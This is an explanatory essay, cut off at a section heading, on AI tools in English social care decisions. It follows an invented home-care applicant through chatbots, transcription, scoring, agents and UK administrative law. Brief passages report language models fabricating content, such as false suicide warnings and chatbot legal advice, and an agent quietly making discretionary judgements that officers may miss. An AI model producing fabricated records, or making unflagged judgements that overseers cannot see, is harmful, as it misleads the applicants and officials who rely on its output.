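# Human judgement in AI-assisted administrative decisions: context, discretion and confidentiality

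## How an administrative decision is made and where AI tools enter

In an administrative decision, an organisation, usually a public body, applies rules or policy to a particular person or case. For example, a council grants a building permit, a tax office settles a year's tax bill, or an agency refuses a student grant. Each decision involves several steps. Staff answer an enquiry, ask questions, write down the answers, read the file, categorise the case, decide, and explain the decision in a letter. Suppliers now sell artificial intelligence (AI) tools for almost all of these steps, and public bodies are buying them.

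### One application for home care

Joan Marsh, an invented applicant, is 83 and lives alone in an English town. She fell in her kitchen in March. Since then she has washed at the sink, because the bath frightens her, and her daughter drives two hours each way at weekends to help. Joan would like the council to pay for a carer to come in every morning.

Her daughter makes the enquiry late on a Sunday. In Bradford she could message Annie, a chat assistant that the council runs on its website and on WhatsApp. According to *Bradford Council*, a case study from the Local Government Association, the councils' membership body, Annie answers only from material that the council has approved, and asks questions when it needs more detail. Anyone who asks more than four questions gets the council's phone number and email address, and a PIN that lets staff open the earlier conversation. Annie has had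 about 50 conversations a week since it launched in October 2025. The council's adult care team takes more than 4,500 calls a month from people looking for services, so most families still reach a person first. West Northamptonshire Council's *Rose* (2026) describes a similar WhatsApp assistant, whose test period runs to November 2026. One of its sample questions is "my mum has dementia and can't cope at home".

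Other tools at this step sort people as well as advise them. Hounslow Council's *Adult Social Care support at the right time, from the right team* (2026) announces a portal where residents refer themselves and "built-in filtering" helps direct the enquiry. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026), by a social care software supplier, offers an assistant that takes phone calls and web chats, collects information and sorts enquiries by urgency or type. If such a tool files Joan under "bathroom equipment" when she needs a care assessment, it has affected her case before anyone at the council has spoken to her.

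The next step is an appointment. BookingLive's *Trusted by Central Government and Local Authorities* advertises online booking for care needs assessments, which is ordinary software. Tovie AI's *Richmond & Wandsworth · Adult Social Care* describes a voice assistant that phones people on a waiting list for occupational therapy and gathers the information staff need to prioritise cases.

Waltham Forest Council's *Getting help from social services* (2026) describes the assessment as a discussion with a council professional, face to face or by phone, about washing, dressing, preparing meals, memory and similar matters, and about what the person wants to achieve. Joan, who is proud, says that she manages, but the social worker notices that the bath is full of folded laundry. A transcription tool is software that records speech, turns it into text and usually writes a summary or fills in a form.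 It will capture Joan's remark but miss the laundry unless somebody mentions it aloud.

These tools have spread fast. Parker (2025) writes in *Transcribing trust* that they took off in the British public sector in 2025 and that newer models are far more accurate. By February 2026, 85 local authorities were using them in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One such tool is Beam's Magic Notes. Newcastle City Council's published record explains that the tool drafts a transcript and summary, which staff review, edit and copy into the council's case system. Beam also builds templates that lay out the notes as a form, such as the assessment under the Care Act 2014, the main English law on adult social care. Kingston Council first used the tool for case reviews and then extended it to care needs assessments, according to the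 Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*.

Joan's file now contains a hospital discharge letter, a note from her doctor, two records of phone calls and the new assessment. A summary tool is a language model that condenses such documents for the decision-maker, and one of Beam's templates draws on several sources at once.

Somebody then has to classify her needs. Under the English eligibility rules, an adult qualifies if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two listed outcomes, such as keeping clean and eating properly, and this has, or is likely to have, a significant effect on their wellbeing. A scoring tool gives a case a score, class or priority, and Australia already uses one to set older people's level of home support. English councils have considered the idea. Kingston Council's *Round 6 Fund application* (2023) sought money to find out whether software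 could "codify a person's care needs and prescriptions". The proposal was for early research, and there was no working tool.

An officer with authority to commit the council's money makes the decision. Joan asked for seven mornings a week, and the officer approves three. According to Newcastle's record, the council does not use its transcription output for automated decisions, so at this step the tools influence the decision through the papers the officer reads. The council then sends a letter, which a language model can easily draft. Training slides from Beam, for example, show a chat window in which staff can ask for a meeting summary to be rewritten as a doctor's letter.

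Joan thinks three mornings are too few and appeals. An appeal, in the broad sense, is any challenge by the person affected, whether inside the organisation or before a tribunal or court. AI tools are being tried at this stage too. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* describes pilots of Justice Transcribe, a Ministry of Justice tool that turns evidence, arguments and spoken rulings at hearings into structured notes.

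### Fixed rules, statistical scores and language models

People call all of these products "AI", which hides large differences in how they work and fail. This affects research too. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 widely cited papers for *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support. Their typology has five classes, but most of the tools relevant to a case like Joan's are of three kinds.

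A fixed-rule system follows instructions that a person has written. It suits the financial side of home care, where an applicant whose savings exceed a set limit pays the full cost. The same facts always give the same answer, and an expert can in principle trace that answer back to a line of code. The system goes wrong when a programmer codes a rule incorrectly, or when a correctly coded rule is applied to circumstances its author did not foresee. Rystrøm and colleagues cite benefit systems in Florida, Texas and California that failed because rules were wrongly coded or the software distorted policy. They also imagine a rule that refuses a benefit after six months' continuous unemployment, which looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. The system repeats such a mistake in every matching case until someone changes the code.

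With a statistical score, nobody writes the rule. Developers feed a program the records of past cases, and the program works out which facts went with which outcomes. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, another of Rystrøm and colleagues' examples, rates the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 by logistic regression. That method multiplies each recorded fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

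p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is a fact about the case (for an older person, it might be age or the number of falls in a year), and each b is a weight the program fitted to past records. Experts can read these weights, but they can't usefully read those of more complex models, such as large neural networks, and have to test such models by checking their output for different cases.

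A score typically goes wrong by repeating past prejudice. Amazon abandoned a recruitment model built on ten years of CVs because it marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, a rule no programmer had written. A score can also mislead without any prejudice. A probability of 30% describes the group of people who share Joan's recorded facts, and it can be accurate for that group while leaving out what matters most in her house.

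Developers train language models on huge collections of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and the finished models can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft. Their output is nearly always fluent, even when the source does not support it. This fabricated content, often called hallucination, is their characteristic error. In its account of transcription tools, CARE, a Christian charity, reports false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Rystrøm and colleagues discuss New York City's MyCity chatbot, which generated advice to businesses that employers could lawfully take a share of their workers' tips. Asking a model to explain its answer may not help much, since the explanation is also generated text and need not reflect how the model produced the answer.

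Real products combine these kinds of tool. Annie generates its replies, but a fixed rule triggers the handover after four questions. In Kingston, Beam's tool for social workers ran on a version of ChatGPT, a general-purpose language model. Newer "agentic" systems carry out several steps in sequence, looking things up and acting on the results. Rystrøm and colleagues consider these systems to be still at an early stage in government.

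### Discretion at the front line

Two careful social workers could disagree, without either breaking a rule, about whether having to wash at a sink has a significant effect on the wellbeing of a woman who used to bathe every day. Discretion is the authority to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) uses Davis's 1969 definition of discretion as an official's freedom "to choose among possible courses of action and inaction". Inaction belongs in the definition because failing to return a call can settle a case as firmly as a refusal.

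*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the classic account of who holds this freedom. Its "street-level bureaucrats" are teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. Lipsky argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to cope with too much work, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A council may adopt a generous home care policy, but what Joan receives still depends on how a social worker with a heavy caseload assesses her situation.

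Staff still have some discretion when rules are tightened. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations in the United States were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively. He also argued that some situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format, and that some call for a response to the person, which takes observation and judgement. His last reason is that discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that their welfare depends on the worker, and so helps to keep the system legitimate.

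Discretion can also do harm. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by requiring staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many employees disliked the plan and wanted to protect their traditional clients, who were poor, elderly white tenants. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files also often went missing, so staff could help a tenant just by finding the right one. Lipsky saw public services alternating between demands for impartial treatment and demands for compassion in special circumstances, with reformers cutting discretion at some times and restoring it at others.

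### From front-line staff to system designers

Computers changed where discretion is exercised. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the Dutch student grants service over several decades. At first, officials knew their applicants and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. But they could also be arbitrary. A young woman might get less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could afford an education.

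The service brought in computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed a student's case only if the student objected. Later, applicants began entering their own data, and the typing jobs started to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from beginning to end, and its designers matter most.

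Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to system designers, who must settle what a vague term in the law means before they can program it. Their answer then applies to everybody. The grants service built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into its system, and the administrative court rejected that reading. Bovens and Zouridis thought the change made decisions more even-handed, but also warned of "digital rigidity". Under the old Dutch system for speeding fines, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing. After the switch to cameras and automatic penalties in 1990, the law no longer allowed this.

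*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives more recent figures. In 2014 computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications, and they settled about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. Staff handled the remaining cases, which the software selected. Even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in systems that had been built up piece by piece over many years.

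It is unclear how far this applies to home care. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process routine cases, and noted that software fits laws with an if/then structure much better than laws that tell an official to weigh interests. The savings test in Joan's case has an if/then structure, but the judgement about her wellbeing does not. A designer's choices can still affect that judgement indirectly. According to Beam's slides, a template sets the headings of a summary and its level of detail, and Beam leads the work of creating templates, with the council's help. If the template has no place for what the social worker saw in the bathroom, the officer who decides may never read about it.

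Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found no single pattern in how automation affects discretion. Discretion shrank most in employment services, where decisions were already standardised, while people kept a larger role in social welfare decisions. Discretion changed least in policing, although the review included only one study of it.

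### The person in the loop

Most of the tools around Joan's application come with a promise that a human stays in the loop, meaning that a person sees or approves an AI output before it takes effect. Putri and Syahrina distinguish this from "human on the loop", where the system acts unless somebody steps in, and "human out of the loop", where nobody does. The label covers a wide range of effort. In Beam's service description, it refers to staff copying and pasting a finished summary into the case system themselves. Lawyers use a stricter concept, meaningful human involvement, which requires that the person really consider the case and be able to change the outcome.

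A check is a staff member's examination of an AI output before anyone uses it, and an override is a decision to depart from the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, can interfere with both. Researchers have studied this bias in experiments. Bovens and Zouridis's article cites early evidence of the problem in a footnote. Groothuis and Svensson found in 2000 that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily.

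## Deciding which steps to automate and which to leave to a person

A council that promises a human in the loop still has to decide which steps need that person. Joan's application passes through perhaps a dozen steps, and a social worker who had to approve every one would spend much of the week approving appointment reminders. Managers have to decide step by step, rather than for social care as a whole, because a tool that books visits well may be very bad at judging need.

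*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) is the closest thing to a published test for deciding what to automate. It is written for public managers in the United States and lists four preconditions: enough money and skilled staff, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of relevant data, and data that represent the people whose cases the system will handle. An agency that meets all four should compare the system with its current process, then prepare for controversy, which grows with the stakes and with how far the software displaces staff. The test is designed for machine learning, and mostly for whole systems. Joan's case needs a test that can be applied to individual steps and takes more account of what she can expect from the council.

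### Five questions to ask of each step

One test for whether to automate a step is whether its criterion is fixed, meaning that two competent people with the same facts would have to give the same answer. The savings limit passes this test, but the judgement about Joan's wellbeing doesn't, even though both come from official rules. Coglianese and Lai point out that developers can't program a vague goal such as fairness until someone has expressed it in numbers, including how much accuracy to give up for it. Language models have removed that obstacle, which is useful but also risky, because a model will produce an answer about Joan's wellbeing as fluently as it adds up her savings, and people can use that answer without noticing that the question was open.

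Whether to automate a step depends partly on whether the relevant facts reach the system. The laundry in Joan's bath, for example, did not reach the transcription tool. Coglianese and Lai contrast matching a DNA sample, for which large datasets exist, with finding out whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a particular junction on 23 July. Facts can also be missing because a record is on paper, two databases have no common identifier, or nobody asked.

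Does the step involve choosing between legitimate aims? A carer visiting every morning would keep Joan safer, but she might lose the habit of looking after herself, and the money could pay for someone else's care. A council may properly care about Joan's safety, her independence and other people's needs, and no amount of information about Joan can determine which matters most.

Does the person affected have a claim to a hearing, meaning a chance to put her case to someone who can change the outcome? The law sometimes requires one, as the next section explains, but people can reasonably expect one in other cases too. Most people would want a hearing before a council turned down half of what they had asked for, though few would insist on one over the time of an appointment.

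Whether to automate a step depends partly on whether someone can find an error and undo it. If software books a visit for the wrong day, the social worker finds out when nobody answers the door. If it files Joan under bathroom equipment, the mistake may stay hidden, because a family that hears nothing may assume the answer was no. Some errors are easy to find but impossible to put right. A council can repay an overcharge, but it can't undo the three months Joan spent washing at the sink.

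Each answer needs to be considered separately rather than combined into a score. Software can complete a step alone where the criterion is fixed, the necessary facts are available to it and mistakes are easy to correct. Where facts are missing, software can prepare the step, but someone who has those facts must complete it. A person with authority must handle any step that involves a choice between aims or a claim to a hearing, however good the software is. Where mistakes are hard to find or undo, staff need to check the output before it takes effect. Coglianese and Lai also distinguish software that supplies an input, software that sets a default, which applies unless someone intervenes, and software that makes the final decision. For example, a suggested priority for Joan's visit may be harmless when staff use it as an input but risky when it is the default.

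A council should also ask whether to use AI for the step at all. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), complains that too many US state leaders skip that question and go straight to asking how to use it. But it makes no sense to hold software to a standard that the present service doesn't meet. Coglianese and Lai observe that if people now wait for hours on the telephone, a chatbot might be much better for them without being ideal.

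### The test applied to Joan's application

The table covers coordination, then communication, then support for the decision itself. It assumes a council whose records are poorly connected, as is common, and some cells would change for a better-equipped council.

| Step | Fixed criterion? | Do the facts reach the system? | Choice between aims? | Claim to a hearing? | Can staff find and undo an error? | Who does it |
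|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking the assessment visit | Yes, a free slot | Mostly, though the daughter's weekends may be missing | No, once someone has set the order of the waiting list | No | Yes, by rebooking | Software |
| Settling who does what between council, hospital and doctor | Partly | No, each body has its own records | Often, as each has its own budget | No, but Joan should know the result | Slowly; a forgotten task may surface only after another fall | Software lists open tasks, staff agree who takes them |
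| Promising a date when care will start | No | Only with access to the care provider's rota | Yes, others are waiting too | No | Hard once the family relies on the date | An officer; software may then confirm it |
| Answering "has my form arrived?" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Software |
| Telling Joan she will get three mornings, not seven | No | No, her reaction matters | Sometimes, between candour and kindness | Yes | No, nobody can take back a bad conversation | The social worker, with a letter to follow |
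| Applying the savings limit | Yes | Yes, if she declares everything | No | Only if she disputes the figures | Yes, by recalculating | Software |
| Condensing the file for the officer | No | Only what somebody wrote down | Indirectly, through what the summary omits | No | Only if someone knows the file | Software drafts, someone who has met Joan checks |
| Judging the effect on her wellbeing | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | On review, after weeks without help | The social worker |
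| Setting the number of mornings | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | On appeal | The officer with authority |

Some steps are harder to classify than they look. Booking a visit is clerical work until there are more applicants than visits. The order of the waiting list then determines whose need comes first, so somebody with authority should choose the rule for that order. Software can then apply the rule.

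Communication can be divided between automation and people in much the same way. A reply about a form passes on a fact, and it does little harm if it is late or clumsy. The call about three mornings is different because Joan may reply with something she was too proud to say at the assessment, and the call is the last easy chance to learn a missing fact. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, cites extensive research showing that the way officials treat people affects whether those people see the outcome as legitimate.

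Automating the easy replies could make time for the hard ones. Coglianese quotes a report in which US federal employees spend only 2% of their time, under an hour a week, communicating with customers and others outside their agencies. But a council short of money might not let its social workers keep the hours that software saves.

### AI agents in coordination work

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that public servants spend only a small part of their time on discretionary decisions compared with administration and coordination. Coordination is therefore an obvious place to use AI agents. In Joan's case, an agent might find out whether the hospital has ordered a bath seat, ask the care provider which mornings are free, and enter both answers in the case system.

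Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents inevitably make small discretionary decisions about which information to include and how to present it, even in steps like these that don't look like decisions. If the agent writes "equipment ordered, need partly met", it has nudged the case towards fewer mornings, and the officer may not realise that it has made a judgement.

Public bodies are not well organised to notice problems that arise after a project is approved. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility approved a digital project when it started, used a new kind of data or reached a new stage. Few people thought of oversight as continuing after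 these approvals. Relations between these units and project teams were often adversarial, and some officials cut back their plans before showing them to anyone.

Approval at set points suits software that doesn't change between approvals. An agent acts continually and uses databases that belong to several departments, so sending each action to a separate unit would be far too expensive. Schmitz and colleagues, who interviewed public officials, conclude that much of the supervision has to move to the departments whose work the agent does, with some central oversight remaining. But the officials described staff outside the digital units as overworked and short of digital skills. The sample was six officials, all recruited through a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so it can't represent public administration in general. They also described existing oversight of digital projects rather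 than experience with agents. Agents have become much more capable since the interviews, which if anything makes the problem more pressing, because an agent can now do more before a person checks its work.

Commitments need separate treatment because people act on them. When an officer tells Joan's daughter that a carer will come from Monday, the daughter may stop driving over. An agent can send the same message, but someone at the council has to be responsible for keeping the commitment. One workable arrangement is to let the agent confirm what an officer has already authorised, such as a free slot on a rota, and block it from offering anything else.

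### What agent benchmarks measure

A council considering buying an agent will probably ask how it scored in tests. The usual test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring. Rystrøm and colleagues used theories of public administration to work out what a useful benchmark for government would contain. Its tasks should be realistic, occur in the public sector or fall under the same requirements, and depend on one another as steps in a real process do. It should also report cost and fairness, for instance whether an agent performs equally well in different languages.

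The researchers searched a preprint archive and the main machine learning conferences and found about 1,300 papers. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the papers against these criteria. To check its labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people assigned to each paper, and refined their definitions over three rounds.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight both followed a whole process and were specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, climate finance and logistics. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

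The model and the human labellers agreed poorly on whether a benchmark follows a process. The model gave this label to 27.3% of papers in the comparison, and the humans to 8.8%. Rystrøm and colleagues reply that the model generally accepted more papers than the humans did, which makes the finding that nothing qualifies safer. That reasoning holds for process and realism, but on public-sector relevance the model accepted fewer papers than the humans, 15.2% against 23.5%, so the review could have missed a few relevant benchmarks.

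Rystrøm and colleagues tested no agents and used only one model, to sort papers, so newer models don't weaken their result, though newer benchmarks could. The result means that a high score on most existing benchmarks gives the council no evidence that an agent would serve Joan and an applicant who speaks little English equally well.

### A language model and child welfare case notes

Child protection offers more direct evidence on decision support. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. Its caseworkers draw up a service plan with each family, setting goals such as a father learning to control his anger, and record calls, visits and emails in case notes. Moon and colleagues wanted to know whether a language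 model could tell from the notes when a family was working on its goals.

They had records for 720 families and randomly sampled 100, taking 25 from each of four groups based on how long the case had lasted. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small enough to run on a local computer, so the records never went to an outside server. They prompted it to summarise a note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed progress towards a given goal, or work on it. Moon read and labelled all 6,031 notes by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency about the doubtful ones.

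To compare the labels they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of notes on which the labels match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the shortest cases the model matched Moon on 80.4% of notes, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and kappa was 0.604. It fell to 0.550 in medium cases and 0.402 in long ones, then rose slightly to 0.470 in the longest, which ran for 388 days or more. Most of the disagreement came from the model marking too many notes as relevant. Among notes that Moon considered irrelevant to the goals, the model marked 26.5% as relevant in short cases and 47.0% in long ones. It missed about 13% to 15% of the relevant notes at every case length.

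Some of these errors look fixable. The researchers had replaced people's names with general labels, so when a goal required a particular parent to act, the model accepted the same action by anyone. "Safety plan" has a special meaning in child welfare, but the model counted notes about safety in general. It also failed to connect a hospital's acronym and the name of a mental health form with a goal about mental health treatment. A larger model, a better prompt or the original names would probably prevent many such mistakes.

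Others were harder to resolve. Under one plan, the agency would get two separated parents to work with a family mediator. The parents were in conflict, and the caseworker became an unwilling go-between, arranging the children's visits. The agency's researchers said management might not count the note about this as progress towards the goal, since mediation wasn't the caseworker's job. But they acknowledged that caseworkers often go beyond their duties to build trust with a family, in which case the note might count. Making a model better at reading notes would not settle which answer it should give.

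Goals also went out of date. A plan might call for a parent to spend more positive time with a child, but if the parent was then put under house arrest, those visits became impossible. Caseworkers turned to the new problem before anyone had revised the plan, so even an accurate count of progress against the old goals would have made them look idle.

Newer models give more reason to doubt the numbers than to doubt this part of the finding. Moon and colleagues tried other local models but completed the analysis only with a small version of Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) doesn't help with this, because it used the same model and method to classify case notes. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), by contrast, tested a different local model,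 with 20 billion parameters. The model sorted records of child maltreatment investigations by the type of substance involved, using categories from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Experts reviewed 900 cases, and precision, the share of the model's labels that were correct, ranged from 92% to 100% for several categories.

Both the task and the model were different, so this isn't a retest, but it does fit the first of the five questions. No manual defines what counts as a family's progress, as one does for the categories of substance. It would help to know how often two experienced caseworkers disagree about progress. Moon's labels come from one main reader, so we can't use the kappa scores to separate the model's failings from the ambiguity of the task.

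The agency's researchers suggested that the tool might still be useful for detecting when the notes had diverged from the plan and prompting the caseworker to look at the goals again. An unnecessary prompt would take a few minutes, and the caseworker would still decide what the divergence meant.

### The case for human judgement

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A statistical score can't do this because it is produced by generalising from earlier cases.

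Social workers generalise too. They have seen many falls and many proud old ladies, and experience is largely a matter of comparing. But a social worker can also ask what is odd about this case, go and look, and drop the comparison if it doesn't fit. Binns's argument seems strongest against scores built on a fixed list of facts. It is less clear how it applies to language models, which can process a fact nobody anticipated and produce a sensible question about it.

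Local knowledge is a second reason to leave some steps to a person. In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein take up Lipsky's account of front-line officials and argue that algorithms also have to bridge the gap between policy and particular decisions, including in new situations that neither the policy nor the training data readily cover. Recording more information, as a supporter of automation might suggest, would help the council with known gaps, such as a form with no box for the state of the bathroom, but not with facts whose importance becomes clear only when someone sees them in person.

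The need to give reasons also matters in deciding which steps to automate. In the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, a core commitment of democratic government is discretion for which officials must give reasons and be accountable. Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that the legitimacy of agencies rests on public faith in their expertise, because legislatures give them great power to respond expertly to changing conditions. If an agency hands its judgement to a system that its own staff can't explain, little of that justification seems to remain.

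Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, think this demands too much, and that an agency can give adequate reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Coglianese compares this to an official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm. The official must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Human decisions can also be opaque, and nobody expects officials to explain fully how they reached them.

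The comparison with a thermometer works for measurements because food has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and a second thermometer can confirm the reading. But Joan's number of mornings doesn't exist until a decision sets it, so no instrument could measure it. If she asks why she got three, proof that the system performs well overall doesn't explain why.

### The case for automation

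Human judgements vary even when they should be identical, and this fault is almost invisible in any single case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call this variability noise. Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. A review on Econlib, an economics website, quotes their finding that 828 senior executives most often expected experts to differ by about 10%. Among the insurance underwriters they studied, the variation was five times what managers had expected.

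Some of the variation arises because one judge is harsher than another, and some because the same judge is tired one day and cheerful the next. In many systems, the largest part comes from how particular judges respond to particular people. One social worker might be strict about equipment but generous to anyone who lives alone, while a colleague might do the opposite.

Benefits decisions can vary widely between decision-makers. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one US Social Security office, who decided claims for disability benefits. One judge granted fewer than 10% of claims and another more than 90%. This variation is the best answer to an argument from individual justice. Joan could have a patient hearing and carefully written reasons, and never learn that another officer would have given her seven mornings. Even if every case received individual attention,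 applicants with the same needs would still get very different amounts of help.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, argue that automation can also make decisions faster and more accurate, and might remove biases that affect human decisions. Delay matters to Joan, who can't bathe while she waits. Coglianese and Lai cite research estimating that algorithms could reduce jailing before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. They also note that correcting one program may be easier than retraining many officials. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, makes a similar case but concedes that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data, or the outcome it predicts, already reflect it.

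Automation removes only some of the noise. Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms noise-free because the same inputs should give the same outputs. That is true of a fixed rule, and of a score while its weights stay the same. But Rystrøm and colleagues note that language models have inherent randomness, and Moon and colleagues tried several prompts because small changes in wording can alter the results. Noise can also enter earlier, when people record the facts. If one social worker writes that a woman "manages washing" and another writes "washes at sink since fall, afraid of bath", even consistent software will treat her as two different cases.

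Not all variation is a fault. "Noise is the variability where you don't want it," Kahneman says in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. Some decisions vary because of real differences between people, and removing that variation would be unfair. But such differences are unlikely to explain most of a range from under 10% to over 90%.

Organisations can reduce noise without automating the decision. Sibony and Sunstein suggest using guidelines, averaging several independent judgements, and breaking a judgement into parts that people assess separately. They also recommend measuring the noise first. A council could do this by giving the same 20 anonymised files to several officers and comparing the hours of care they approve. Sibony and Sunstein accept that replacing people with algorithms would sometimes violate the expectation of "a fair hearing by a qualified human".

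Keeping people involved also raises a fairness problem. Binns warns that systems may apply human judgement unevenly, so that some people get individual attention and others don't. Joan has a daughter who telephones, but an applicant without one may get whatever the software proposed. A later section examines the evidence on whether staff improve a score when they override it.

Coglianese suggests separating listening from deciding. Courts and lawmakers would consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision, which would bring back all the flaws of human decisions for the sake of one virtue. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, also observes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the right to a human decision. Coglianese's proposal makes sense for a tax bill but is incomplete for home care, because someone who listens properly to Joan is likely to learn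 things that ought to change the result. A sympathetic listener who could not reopen the decision might well make her angrier.

### Limits that a perfectly accurate model would leave

If a supplier could offer a model that never misread a note, fabricated content or made a wrong prediction, many objections would disappear. The hospital acronym would cause no trouble, Joan would not end up in the wrong queue, and staff could stop checking summaries against the file for mistakes.

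Even perfectly accurate predictions wouldn't settle which aims a service should put first, because that isn't a question of fact. Moon and colleagues note that correct predictions don't necessarily lead to better services when good foster homes or housing are scarce. The same is true when morning care visits are scarce. Even if the model predicted exactly who would fall this winter without a carer and who would only be lonely and unwashed, dividing the available hours between them would still mean deciding what the service is for. Councillors could settle more of this in advance by writing stricter rules, but they would then be making the choice themselves, for everyone at once.

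A model's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. If a file doesn't mention the laundry, even a perfect summary of it will leave the laundry out. The council could collect more information, even by putting sensors in Joan's bathroom, but that raises the question of how much privacy she should have to give up to get help with washing.

The officer can approve three mornings because the council has given that person the power to spend its money, and somebody has to answer for how it is spent. A recommendation from software, even a correct one, remains a recommendation until a person or body with that power adopts it. The council might, where the law allows, adopt a whole class of recommendations in advance, but it would still have to answer for them.

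The claim to a hearing is more open to dispute, because a perfect model would make hearings pointless if their only purpose were to produce correct results. Coglianese, who is as friendly to automation as anyone in this debate, says that hearings and reasons are about more than accurate outcomes. People want officials to listen to them and acknowledge their situation, particularly when the answer is no. How much delay and expense this justifies varies from step to step. It justifies very little for the savings limit, where an officer who redid a correct sum by hand would only keep Joan waiting.

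## What the law requires of the person who decides

The officer who approves Joan's three mornings works under two bodies of law. Administrative law governs how any public body uses its powers, and judges developed most of it with human officials in mind. Data protection and AI legislation adds rules for automated decisions.

Sales (2025) explains in *AI and Public Law* that judges ask whether a public body followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and reached a result within the range of reasonable responses. If Joan took the council to court, the judge would therefore not normally ask whether seven mornings would have been better. Lord Sales is a justice of the UK Supreme Court, but he was giving a lecture to government lawyers, so his views on automation are informed opinion and not legally binding.

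### The authorised person must decide

When Parliament gives a power to a particular person or body, nobody else may use it without permission. Under the Local Government Act 1972, a council can arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council to carry out its functions, but the list doesn't include software. Ministers have more freedom because, under the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 case, officials in their department can act for them. Sales warns against assuming that either kind of permission extends to an automated system, since the legislators often had no such system in mind. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way.

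Sales thinks this may not be a significant issue where an official actively decides and uses AI as an aid. Courts have long allowed officials to take advice, provided the adviser doesn't dictate the result. But a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice had given away the power to decide.

Suppose Joan's council bought a tool that read her file and proposed three mornings. The officer could lawfully agree with the proposal, but an officer who approved forty of them in an afternoon without opening a file would struggle to show that a person had decided those cases. According to Sales, using such a tool could be lawful where the human can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. The last condition is quite demanding, since an officer who had read only a summary might not meet it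 if it were taken literally.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

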